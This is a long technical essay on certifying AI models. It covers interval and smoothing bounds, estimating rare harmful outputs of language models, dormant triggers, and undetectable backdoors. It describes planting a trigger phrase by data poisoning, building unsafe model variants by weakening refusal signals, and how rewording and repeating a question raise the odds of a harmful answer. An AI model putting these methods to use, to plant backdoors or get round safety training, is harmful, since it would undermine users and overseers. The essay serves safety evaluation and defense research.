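Adversarial examples are real failures. A verifier can also fail to certify a network that has none, because its limits are too wide.

Suppose each neuron adds up 784 values with weights of 1/28 or −1/28, with random signs, which keeps typical values roughly the same size from layer to layer. If every pixel can change by up to one brightness step, or 0.004, a neuron in the first layer can change by up to 784 × 0.004 / 28, or 0.11. This limit is exact, because some change to the image achieves it. For later layers, interval bound propagation assumes that all 784 neurons in the previous layer reach their limits at once, which gives limits of 3.1 for the second layer and 86 for the third. But a random layer of this kind at most roughly doubles the Euclidean length of a change, so the true change in a third-layer neuron cannot be much above 0.9. The proved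 limit is therefore about a hundred times too wide.

Splitting an input's range into pieces narrows the intervals, but splitting all 784 ranges at once produces far too many cases. Ochnio and de Angelis (2025), in *Subinterval Sensitivity for High Dimensional Models*, avoid this by splitting one range at a time. They ranked a small network's 16 parameters by importance with only 800 evaluations, splitting each parameter's range into 50 pieces. When they replaced the interval calculations with black-box sampling, parameters with no effect appeared to matter. They advise against the black-box version for models with more than five inputs.

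Randomised smoothing has a different problem, because it certifies a Euclidean radius, and the limit this implies on the change to each input value is smaller by a factor of √d. A radius of 1 corresponds to 9 brightness steps per pixel for a 784-pixel image, but to less than one step per value for the VGG-16 images described earlier.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved that a different choice of noise does not solve this, for a large class of noise distributions. They measured the size of a change by its p-norm:

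(|δ₁|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p)

The ℓp norm of a change to an image is its Euclidean length for p = 2, and approaches the largest change to any one pixel as p grows. For p above 2, the largest radius that smoothing can certify shrinks at least as fast as d^(−(1/2 − 1/p)), where d is the number of inputs. Going from 784 to 150,528 inputs divides this limit by 3.7 for p = 4, and by nearly 14 when the norm is the largest change to any one pixel.

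The Euclidean radius need not shrink as the input dimension d grows. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) notes that the formula for the radius does not contain d, and that engineers can add more noise to larger images. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites an upper limit on the radius that includes a factor of 1/√d, but the limit also includes a factor close to the length of the noise vector. That length grows in proportion to √d if the noise per pixel stays the same, so the two factors roughly cancel for ordinary Gaussian noise.

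Double sampling randomised smoothing, a later improvement, also uses votes under a second noise distribution and can certify a Euclidean radius that grows in proportion to √d. Where it achieves that rate, the limit per pixel no longer shrinks as images get larger.

### What the remedies leave uncertified

Narrowing a model's operational domain can make exhaustive testing possible. If a chatbot's users can only choose from five menus of 20 options each, there are 3.2 million possible prompts, and a developer can test them all. Those tests don't certify the chatbot for free text. A camera's domain is much harder to narrow. Halving the range of every pixel still leaves all 784 pixels as inputs, and limiting the images to "clear photographs of a warehouse" would require a detector that needs its own certificate.

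The inevitability theorem no longer applies if the classifier can abstain from answering, although an attacker can still try to force it to abstain. Forced abstention is mostly a nuisance for a cart that can stop safely, but it is more serious for an aircraft that has to keep flying.

**A few meaningful parameters.** An engineer could describe the cart's camera images with five numbers: the person's distance and angle, the shade of their clothes, the brightness of the scene and the amount of dirt on the lens. Testing ten values of each takes 100,000 computer-generated pictures, which is manageable. *A Lipschitz Matrix for Parameter Reduction in Computational Science* (2019) explains that the computation needed in the worst case to approximate, average or maximise a function depends on how many small regions it takes to cover the inputs, which falls sharply if only a few directions matter.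 The engineer still needs a limit on the slope to cover the gaps between the tested values. Images that the five numbers cannot produce also stay uncertified, including those with a second person, a sticker on a jacket or adversarial changes to individual pixels.

Simplifying images before classifying them is less effective than training the network on adversarial examples. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tried simplifying them with JPEG compression and an AI denoiser, but networks generally remained easier to fool with larger images. Adversarial training gave the most robust network in all but one of their twelve combinations of image collection and resolution.

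Pal and colleagues instead use the structure of the data to certify a classifier. They assume that each class lies close to a flat surface with few dimensions, and derive certified regions from the training examples. On handwritten digits, they certified some changes to the images that randomised smoothing could not. The method does not certify data that violate the assumption.

The LipNeXt image classifiers described earlier have a built-in limit on their slope, which certifies that their answer for each image they process stays the same within a neighbourhood of that image. The limit cannot certify in advance that the answers are right across the whole domain, because examples with known labels could never cover it. A ball of radius 1 around an example fills only about 10⁻⁶⁵³ of the cube of 784-pixel images.

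A limit on the output is simpler and does not depend on the number of inputs. If a final step caps the cart's speed at 1 metre per second, whatever speed the network outputs, the cap holds for every possible image, including those with a dormant trigger. It does not certify that the cart should be moving at all.

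## Can the rare failures of language models be estimated?

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one query in ten million. A test with 10,000 queries has a one in a thousand chance of showing the failure even once, but at a billion queries a day, the chatbot would give about 100 dangerous answers daily. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT alone. Ruling out this failure rate by counting would take about 30 million test queries with no failures.

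Since 2024, researchers have developed ways to estimate such probabilities from far fewer runs. These estimates are often useful, but a safety case usually needs an upper bound, and an estimate can be far too low without any sign of the error.

### One question, many answers

A language model usually chooses each token at random, using probabilities it has calculated, so it can refuse a question once and give a dangerous answer when asked again. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the query produces a particular behaviour.

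In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five models that their developers had trained for safety. None of the questions contained a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get around a model's safety training. The team generated one answer per question by always choosing the most likely next token, then sampled 10,000 answers at random.

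| Model | Questions with a harmful single answer | Questions with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An average over all answers may not show how many prompts can cause a failure. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, tested Qwen2.5-7B on 5,694 prompts. The share of unsafe answers was 7.50% with five answers per prompt and 7.54% with 150, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer doubled, from 771 to 1,554. Apparently safe prompts were more likely to fail later if they were similar in meaning to known failures. When the researchers ranked the apparently safe prompts by predicted risk, the top tenth contained a quarter of the hidden failures.

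### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures common and then corrects for having done so. The analyst draws samples from a different distribution, called the proposal, under which failures occur more often. Each failure counts with a weight, which is its original probability p(x) divided by its probability under the proposal, q(x). The estimate from n samples is:

(1/n) × Σ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), where the sum includes only the samples that are failures

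Suppose a chatbot almost always refuses a certain request, but with probability 10⁻⁵ it begins with "Sure" and complies. An analyst alters the model so that it complies half of the time, raising the probability of every complying answer by the same factor. Each failure then has a weight of 10⁻⁵/0.5, or 2 × 10⁻⁵. If 500 of 1,000 samples are failures, the estimate is 500 × 2 × 10⁻⁵ / 1,000 = 10⁻⁵, with a standard error of about 3%. Plain sampling would need about 100 million answers to be as precise.

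The hard part is finding a good proposal distribution. Wu and Hilton (2024) started this line of research in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, using small models of one, two and four layers. They always took the most likely token as the output, so only the input was random. The inputs were strings of independently chosen tokens, such as hexadecimal characters or Spanish words. They counted it as a "failure" when the model predicted one particular token next.

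The experiment used 256 target tokens for each model and each of eight kinds of input, with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Measuring the true probabilities took 4.3 billion random inputs, but each estimation method was allowed only 65,536 runs. One of the two importance samplers chooses the token at each input position separately, favouring tokens that raise the target's score. The other changes one token at a time in a random walk towards high scores, so it can find combinations of tokens that raise the score together. The random walk did better on the larger models, probably because their behaviour depends more on such combinations.

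Angell and colleagues applied the idea to whole answers. Their proposal is an unsafe version of the same model, made by weakening an internal signal associated with refusal. To keep the weights stable, they mix in some of the original model's probabilities and can switch to the original model after the first few tokens. They choose these settings on a tenth of the questions, then use one proposal for every question. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near 10⁻⁴.

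The check is weakest for the rarest failures, though. It used 10,000 plain samples per question, so a failure with probability 10⁻⁴ would appear only once on average, and the comparison excluded questions whose samples contained no failures.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) tested much rarer events, whose probabilities could be established independently. The method retrains the model's weights to make the event more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. The training signal only has to rise as the event gets closer, so the method can start without examples of the event. For events in which particular tokens appear, with probabilities from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2 Small, 95% of estimates for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ were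 typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That accuracy is impressive for a one-in-a-billion event, but an error of that size matters if the certified limit is only ten times higher than the estimate.

### When the proposal misses a way to fail

Now suppose the chatbot in the example can also fail by refusing at first and then giving the dangerous instructions anyway, which it does with probability 9 × 10⁻⁵. Its total failure probability is then 10⁻⁴. The analyst does not know about this behaviour, and the altered model does it only once in a million answers.

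A sample of 1,000 answers will miss the second behaviour 999 times out of 1,000. The analyst then gets the same estimate as before, 10⁻⁵, which is ten times too low. The standard error is still about 3%, because it reflects only the failures in the sample. When the sample does include the second behaviour, a single answer with a weight of 90 raises the estimate to about 0.09, which is 900 times too high. The estimates average to the true value over many repetitions, but an analyst who runs the procedure once will almost certainly report a figure that is too low.

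Yang and colleagues call this problem under-coverage. They point out that we cannot tell from a sample's weights whether the proposal covers failures missing from the sample. A measure of coverage calculated from the samples is least reliable where coverage is worst.

Proposals have missed failures in practice. Liu and colleagues tested several methods on requests for help with illegal goods, using 1,024 samples per run. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer about once in 400 attempts, so plain sampling would have found two or three failures per run. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which uses a learned proposal, found none in five runs and estimated the probability of a harmful answer as zero.

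They also changed the definition of failure after sampling, as a developer might when a safety policy changes. Two importance-sampling methods had used proposals designed to find extremely toxic stories. When the researchers lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the samples, both methods' estimates were about 60% too low.

One safeguard is to draw some samples from the original model. If a tenth of the analyst's 1,000 samples come from there, no weight can exceed 10. But only those 100 samples provide evidence about failures that the proposal misses, and if none of them fails, the failure probability could still be as high as about 3%. The upper bound is therefore no better than plain testing would give. Angell and colleagues mix the two models at every token, which limits the weights much less tightly because the weights from each token multiply. If the original model makes up a tenth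 of the mixture at each of ten tokens, the weight could in principle reach 10¹⁰.

A lower bound on the failure probability is much easier to get. Importance sampling does not overestimate on average, so by Markov's inequality there is at most a 5% chance that the estimate is 20 or more times the true value. An estimate of 10⁻⁵ therefore shows with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at least 5 × 10⁻⁷, even if the proposal misses other failures. The estimate gives no corresponding upper bound, because the missed failures could have any probability that plain testing has not already excluded. Importance sampling can refute a claim that a model is safe, but it cannot establish one without evidence that the proposal covers every important way to fail.

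Importance sampling, like plain testing, depends on judging the answers correctly. The automated judge that Broadwater and Broadwater used agreed with a human on 80% of a sample of 200 answers. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, plain sampling will give an estimated failure rate of about 10⁻³ even for a model that never fails.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting avoids the need for a proposal by breaking a rare event into a series of more common ones. If each level is harder to reach than the last, the failure probability is the product of conditional probabilities:

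P(failure) = P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × … × P(failure, given the last level)

The analyst starts with, say, 1,000 random samples and scores how close each is to failure. The lowest score among the top tenth sets the first level. The analyst copies that top tenth until there are 1,000 samples again, randomly changes them while keeping their scores from falling below that level, and repeats the process. If failure is the sixth level and a tenth of the samples reach each level, the estimated probability of failure is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

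Subset simulation, described earlier, works in much the same way. Both methods depend on the score, so both have difficulty with dormant triggers.

Liu and colleagues use a related method on answers that the model has only partly written. Suppose there are 100 unfinished answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and two look likely to end in failure. They replace those two with 50 copies that share their total weight of 0.02, so each copy has a weight of 0.0004. They then reduce the other 98 to 50 answers that share the remaining 0.98. The original model continues all 100, and the estimate is the total weight of those that end in failure. The estimate is correct on average however they choose which answers to copy, but a poor choice makes failures hard to find.

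They tested this on toxic stories from a small model, with a true probability of about 1.24 in 100,000. Using 14,336 samples per run, one of their best versions gave an average of 1.25 in 100,000 over 40 runs, but the spread between runs was 2.07 in 100,000, larger than the estimate. When the program grouped unfinished answers at random, about nine runs in ten returned zero. However, this method worked well at the lower toxicity threshold, where its estimates were off by 1% to 14%, because the samples came from the original model and not from a proposal specialised in one kind of failure.

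### Extrapolating from internal values

The probability of a failure can sometimes be estimated even when no search can find an input that causes it. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into a string of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen string, but we can easily estimate the string's probability as 2⁻²⁵⁶ by treating the output as random.

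They therefore also tried activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to a network's activations, the intermediate values it computes, and estimates how often those values would lead to the rare output. Their main version works as follows:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record its activations just before it scores the possible next tokens.
2. Split each set of activations into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample, so that adding them restores the original.
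3. Combine each first part with every second part, which gives n² artificial sets of activations.
4. Calculate the share of these for which the target token would have the highest score.

With 65,536 runs, this gives 4.3 billion artificial cases, enough to register a probability of 10⁻⁹. But it treats the two parts as independent, and uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. If a trigger leaves no trace in the activations from ordinary inputs, recombining them is unlikely to give the right probability. (Other researchers estimate probabilities from a network's structure without sampling at all.)

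In Wu and Hilton's experiments, this method did worse than both importance samplers but better than fitting a normal curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. Fitting the curve did barely better than guessing the same probability for every token.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply multilevel splitting to a model's activations. They fit a heavy-tailed distribution to the activations and move samples step by step towards the region where the target token is the model's top prediction. This avoids searching through text, but some of the activations the method finds may not correspond to any text. They describe the result as an estimate of risk under the fitted distribution, which does not certify the model.

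Another kind of extrapolation starts from a less safe model. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri blend the token scores of Qwen 3 4B with those of a version that no longer refuses. They measure how often various blends comply with a harmful request and extend the trend to the original model. If blends with 70%, 80% and 90% of the original model comply 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the time, the forecast for the original model is 0.01%.

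They used this to predict which requests the model would fulfil at least once in 100,000 attempts, among those it had refused 100 times. The method needed up to 30 times fewer runs than plain sampling to do as well, and it did better than importance sampling. This shows that it can rank requests by risk, which is easier than getting each probability right. Pernice and Aranguri say the straight-line trend is only an empirical pattern and may not hold elsewhere. There is also no reason to expect it to hold if the original model can fail in a way that the unsafe version cannot.

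### How to score an estimate

Comparing these methods requires a rule for scoring errors, and the choice of rule can change which method wins. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability p and an estimate e, it is:

p/e − ln(p/e) − 1

This measure penalises an estimate that is too low more than one that is too high by the same factor. It is infinite if the estimate is zero, and importance samplers often return zero for the rarest events. Wu and Hilton avoided this by fitting a correction to each method's results, but that requires the true probabilities, which a developer would not have.

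Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that stays finite:

p^(α−2) × ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = p to t = e

The small constant ε prevents an infinite penalty at zero. The parameter α sets how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate. The two errors count about equally at α = 1.5, and α = 2 nearly reproduces the Itakura–Saito loss. The table shows the penalties when the true probability is one in a million. The last column uses α = 1.5 and ε = 3.5 × 10⁻¹², the value in the main comparison.

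| Estimate | Itakura–Saito loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times too high | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Ten times too low | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| Zero | infinite | about 1,065 |

With this balanced setting and no correction, their splitting method beat all the older ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with Wu and Hilton's activation method on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates more heavily, the activation method beat theirs because it tends to overestimate. A safety engineer might reasonably prefer that tendency, but the method's estimates still aren't bounds, because it can underestimate on a new model.

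Even the "true" probabilities are uncertain for events this rare. An event with probability 10⁻⁹ occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its estimated probability has a relative standard error of 48%.

### Forecasting from the worst queries

The methods so far estimate the probability of one specified event. A developer also wants to know how bad the worst query will be once millions of people use the model. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* describes a jailbreak that fails thousands of times in testing but works after a million attempts in use.

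Jones and colleagues forecast such cases with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extreme events such as record floods. They measure the elicitation probability p of each test query and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p). If the scores have the tail the method assumes, the highest ones fall on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rarity. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

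In terms of the original probabilities, each tenfold increase in the number of queries then divides the logarithm of the worst elicitation probability by the same factor. In this invented example, the exponent halves each time:

| Number of queries | Typical worst elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ | measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | measured |
| 10,000 | 10⁻² | forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹ | forecast |

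The forecast is sensitive to small changes in the data. If the worst of 1,000 queries had a probability of 10⁻⁵ instead, the forecast for 10,000 queries would fall from 10⁻² to about 7 × 10⁻⁴.

In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence per substance, which takes a single run. They used the results from 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to the results of all the sampled queries instead of the ten worst, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

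That is a clear improvement, but an upper bound that failed a third of the time would be useless in a safety case. The forecasts are also reliable only if the worst queries in deployment continue the pattern of the worst queries in testing. A dormant trigger missing from the test queries would not change the forecast, just as it would not change the curve that RoMA fits.

### Whose queries?

A distribution of random tokens can be defined exactly, but nobody types such prompts. AI-written queries and collections of harmful questions are more realistic, but they reflect the choices of whoever wrote the AI's instructions or the questions. Angell and colleagues say it would be extremely valuable to model the ordinary prompts of real users and estimate failure rates from those. Jones and colleagues hope that past queries, or those from a small trial release, will represent future ones for many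 risks. This seems reasonable for a stable product with cooperative users, but less so when a new ability leads people to use the model in new ways. The experiments by Jones and colleagues do not test such changes.

Small changes in wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each question, without trying to defeat the safety training. For one question about demeaning people, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³ with the most harmful rewording. They used the results from 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst cases among the rest, with good accuracy. However, they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same question could appear in both groups, which makes this an easier test than predicting the worst cases for new questions.

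Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution wide enough to give every possible input some probability. This would help if no query were more than K times as common in use as in the test distribution, because then:

P(failure in use) ≤ K × P(failure in the test distribution)

If K is 1,000, limiting failures to one in a million queries in use requires limiting them to one in a billion under the test distribution. But a user who finds a prompt that causes a failure can send it every time. If the test distribution comes from a text generator that gives each token of that prompt a one in ten chance, a 100-token prompt has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so K for this user is 10¹⁰⁰. No estimate of the failure probability could be precise enough to make the resulting bound useful.

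An alternative is to search for failures directly. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can find failures too rare to occur in practice and still miss others, because it tries the wrong inputs or stops too early. It also doesn't measure how common failures are.

Users trying to get a harmful answer can both reword a question and repeat it. A user who asked Phi-4 the demeaning question 1,000 times in its original wording would have an estimated chance of about one in 200 million of getting a harmful answer. With the one of the 25 rewordings most likely to produce a harmful answer, the chance would be about 78%.

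## Does a mechanistic explanation add anything that a bound lacks?

Most of the tests and estimates described so far can miss a dormant trigger. Shakhovska and colleagues prove that any certificate based only on a model's answers to the certification data can miss one. They conclude that a certifier also needs evidence about how the model reaches those answers. The proof is correct, but it rules out less than they claim.

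### Two models that sampled data cannot separate

The theorem covers every measure that an analyst can calculate from sampled inputs, the correct answers and the model's answers. Accuracy is one, and so is calibration, which compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. Conformal coverage, the share of cases in which a conformal range contains the truth, is another. The proof has four steps:

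1. Choose an input feature *v* that is 0 throughout the certification data.
2. Take a reliable model *f* that ignores *v*, and build a second model *f′* by adding W × *v* to its score.
3. On the certification data W × *v* is 0, so the two models give every input the same score. Any measure calculated from their answers is therefore the same for both.
4. In use, let *v* be 1 for some inputs. The score of *f′* rises by W on those inputs, and if W is large enough its answers change and its accuracy falls.

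A test based on the sampled answers therefore flags the bad model exactly as often as the good one. The models differ in their sensitivity map, the rate at which the score changes with each input, because only *f′* responds to *v*. When Shakhovska and colleagues built such a pair with W = 8, the two models' accuracy, calibration and coverage agreed to within rounding error. Once *v* became active, one model was 82% accurate and the other 41%.

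The feature does not have to be completely dormant. The two coverage figures still differed by less than 0.005 when *v* had a standard deviation of up to 0.1 in the certification data.

### What the theorem leaves open

This is an existence result. Shakhovska and colleagues do not claim that deployed models usually contain such a feature, though they point out that a planted trigger or a sensor channel that is silent in normal conditions would have the same form.

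The theorem also concerns only sampled data. A tester with black-box access who suspects a silent sensor channel can set *v* to 1 and watch the two models disagree. Shakhovska and colleagues say that, under the theorem's limits on information, nobody can certify a model against this kind of failure through a vendor's interface, but that is true only of a certifier who just draws samples. Testers who choose their own inputs still have to guess what to try, which is difficult because the trigger could be any phrase.

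A verifier doesn't have to guess the phrase. Suppose the good model's score is 2*x* and the bad model's is 2*x* + 8*v*, where *x* can be anything from −1 to 1 and *v* anything from 0 to 1. The property to prove is that the score is negative whenever *x* is at most −0.5. For those values of *x*, the good model's highest score is −1, which proves the property, and the bad model's is −1 + 8 = 7, which refutes it.

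Shakhovska and colleagues count certified robustness among the guarantees that cannot separate the models. This is true for small regions around the data. If *v* can only reach 0.1, the bad model's highest score is −0.2 and both models pass. But a proof over a wider set can separate them. Under the theorem, separating the models therefore requires evidence from beyond the sampled data, which a computer can supply from the weights without any human account of the mechanism.

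Looking inside the model is not always enough either. In the example above, the slope with respect to *v* is the same everywhere, so it is visible at any input. A network can hide a trigger better than that. An example is the earlier trigger that adds 10 to the output only when nine features are all present. If each feature is 0 or 1, a single ReLU can compute it:

10 × ReLU(v₁ + … + v₉ − 8)

When seven or fewer features are present, this term and its slope are both 0, so a sensitivity map made from ordinary inputs looks the same with or without the trigger.

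Shakhovska and colleagues ran into this problem. They adapted a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to predict which Telegram posts people would forward, and planted a trigger phrase in part of the training data. When a fifth of the training posts in one class contained the phrase, adding it to a post from the other class produced the wrong answer 99% of the time, compared with 39% for the unpoisoned model. Coverage on clean data stayed between 88% and 90%. Their audit of the model's explanations also missed the trigger because it examined only clean inputs, which they report as a limitation of the method.

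The audit did better on a simpler text classifier, where the measured change in the explanation rose from 0.10 to 0.18 as the attack's success rate rose from 28% to 88%. But the certificate allows a change of up to 0.20, so the compromised classifier would still have passed.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

A backdoor is a trigger that the person who trained a model can use later. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines a backdoor as undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one.

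"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a dishonest trainer can give any classifier a backdoor that is undetectable with black-box access. The proof relies on digital signatures, which are easy to check but practically impossible to forge without a secret key. The holder of the key can produce inputs that activate the backdoor, but anyone else would need an infeasible amount of computation to find even one input on which the original and altered models differ. This result is much stronger than the separation theorem because it holds even when the tester can choose any inputs.

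For two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer, even someone who has the weights and the training data cannot detect the backdoor. The trainer follows the agreed training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. The result assumes that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

This also limits formal verification. Suppose a training method always produces robust classifiers, but a dishonest trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor in them. A sound verifier cannot prove that a backdoored classifier is robust. If it could quickly prove that the honestly trained classifiers are robust, it would detect the backdoor, contrary to the assumption. It must therefore fail on the honest classifiers too or take too long. The same reasoning implies that networks designed to make proofs easy have some protection. If a Lipschitz bound certifies a radius around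 an image, no backdoor can change the answer within that radius.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the white-box result to deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, whose later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and whose inputs are whole numbers. The backdoor gives the trainer pairs of very different inputs that produce almost the same output. A Lipschitz bound does not exclude such pairs, because it only limits how far apart the outputs can be.

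Unlimited computing power would hardly help an inspector tell whether the trainer had planted the backdoor. If the first layer compresses *n* numbers to *m*, the chance of telling a backdoored network from an honestly trained one beats guessing by at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For 10,000 numbers compressed to 100, that limit is about 0.1. Honestly trained networks also contain the pairs of inputs that the backdoor exploits, but the dishonest trainer knows how to find them. Even a perfect account of the network's mechanism would therefore reveal little about what its trainer knows.

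*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers a wider class of models, but Bogdanov and colleagues point out that its construction requires even honest models to contain deliberately scrambled circuits, and that the method is far from practical.

All of these results concern a dishonest trainer, and none shows that ordinary training hides triggers this well. When the concern is a dishonest trainer, evidence about the training is more useful than an explanation of the network. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest requiring the trainer to prove that the agreed algorithm ran correctly, using random numbers the trainer did not choose.

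### When an explanation shortens a proof

The best evidence that explanations help with bounds comes from a very small problem. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models. These had a single layer, which used attention to decide how much weight to give each number.

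The networks learned a simple method of giving far more attention to larger numbers, then copying whatever they attend to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so in the sequence 12, 50, 48, 7 the number 50 gets about 12 times as much attention as 48.

Gross and colleagues turned this explanation into programs that calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy from the weights. Each program sets whatever the explanation leaves out to its least favourable possible value, which they call pessimal ablation. They wrote 102 versions that rely on the explanation to different degrees. "Unexplained dimensions" in the table are the free parameters still needed to describe the network's behaviour.

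| Proof | Unexplained dimensions | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million sequences | 2³⁰ | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 |
| Use part of the explanation | 2¹⁴ | 2²⁵ | 0.953 |
| Use more of it | 2¹³ | 2²¹ | 0.70 |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding two parts | 2¹³ | 2²¹ | 0.35 |
| Also simplify the direct path from input to output, with a crude error limit | 2¹³ | 2²¹ | 0.000003 |

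The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first. It uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average, so a network that is right on certain simpler sequences, with at most three different numbers, must also be right on the original sequence. The program therefore checks only the simpler sequences. It assumes the worst case for the order of the numbers in each one, because the explanation indicates that order hardly matters.

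The third proof also uses the finding that attention depends mainly on a number's size, so it can treat all sufficiently small numbers as one group. Explanations that matched the network more closely gave better bounds. Among proofs of similar length that simplified the attention in the same way, the bound was higher for networks whose attention really was that simple.

These bounds are still loose for a safety case. A typical network gets about 13,000 of the 16.8 million sequences wrong, but the second proof allows for nearly 790,000 errors and the third for about five million. Errors caused by a dormant trigger could easily fit within that gap. Testing a network on 3,000 random sequences would typically reveal two or three errors, which supports an upper limit of 0.2% or 0.3% on the failure rate with 95% confidence. This test takes about 25 billion operations, counted the same way, which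 is more than the second proof needs but trivial for a modern computer. The second proof's bound is certain, but it only limits failures to 4.7%.

### How unexplained noise makes a bound vacuous

Gross and colleagues say the main obstacle is noise, meaning the parts of the weights where they could find no structure. Suppose a network's correct answer leads by 0.5, and 100 unexplained terms each add 0.01 to that lead or subtract 0.01 from it. If the signs are random, the terms typically total about 0.1, and the answer is almost always right. But because a proof cannot assume random signs, it has to cover the case where all 100 terms reduce the lead. The total reduction is then 1, which is more than the lead.

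The same thing happened in their networks. Four matrices multiplied together determine the attention, and the strongest pattern in the product is about 620 times stronger than the next, so a simple approximation of the product is very accurate. But when they approximated each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound became trivial. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why random errors don't build up. If so, better interpretability research might not solve the problem.

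Later work has extended the method without removing this obstacle. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) uses compact proofs to compare rival explanations of the small algebra networks mentioned earlier. The newer explanation gave better bounds with shorter proofs. This seems a very good use of the method, because researchers can compare explanations numerically instead of arguing about which is more convincing.

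Gross and colleagues had to write their proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how a program could derive one automatically from a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that describes the activity in several layers as a combination of a few features. The proof follows the error from layer to layer:

error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error from this layer

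Here K is each layer's Lipschitz constant. If K is 3 and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the bound on the total error after ten layers is about 295, far too large to be useful.

The resulting bounds are vacuous for whole models, but not for a single layer of the type that processes each word separately. In a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the researchers also trained crosscoders that concentrate each neuron's activity in one feature. Keeping only that feature preserved about 60% of a layer's contribution, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. That makes proofs easier, but a proof would still have to bound the missing 40%.

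*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) says that compact proofs generally need mechanistic explanations to give non-vacuous bounds. This seems right for short proofs about ordinary networks. It would be wrong as a claim about bounds in general, since verifiers proved many properties of ACAS Xu without a mechanistic explanation.

### Estimating from the weights without running the model

An estimate can assume that noise is random, whereas a proof has to allow for the worst case. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), from the research nonprofit Alignment Research Center, use estimation in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network that alternates weighted sums with a simple non-linear step such as ReLU.

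If the input to a single ReLU is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a formula gives the exact average output, which is 1/√(2π) or about 0.399. Sampling would need about 21,000 random inputs to estimate that average with a standard error of 1% of its value.

The method extends this idea to a whole network by tracking cumulants, numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. The first are the means, the next are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure departures from a normal distribution. It works as follows:

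1. Write down the cumulants of the input distribution.
2. At each weighted sum, use the weights to calculate the new cumulants.
3. At each non-linear step, approximate the new cumulants with a series and drop the higher-order terms.
4. Read off the mean at the output.

Dropping those terms introduces little error in a wide random network. Each neuron adds up many small, weakly related contributions, so its input is close to normally distributed.

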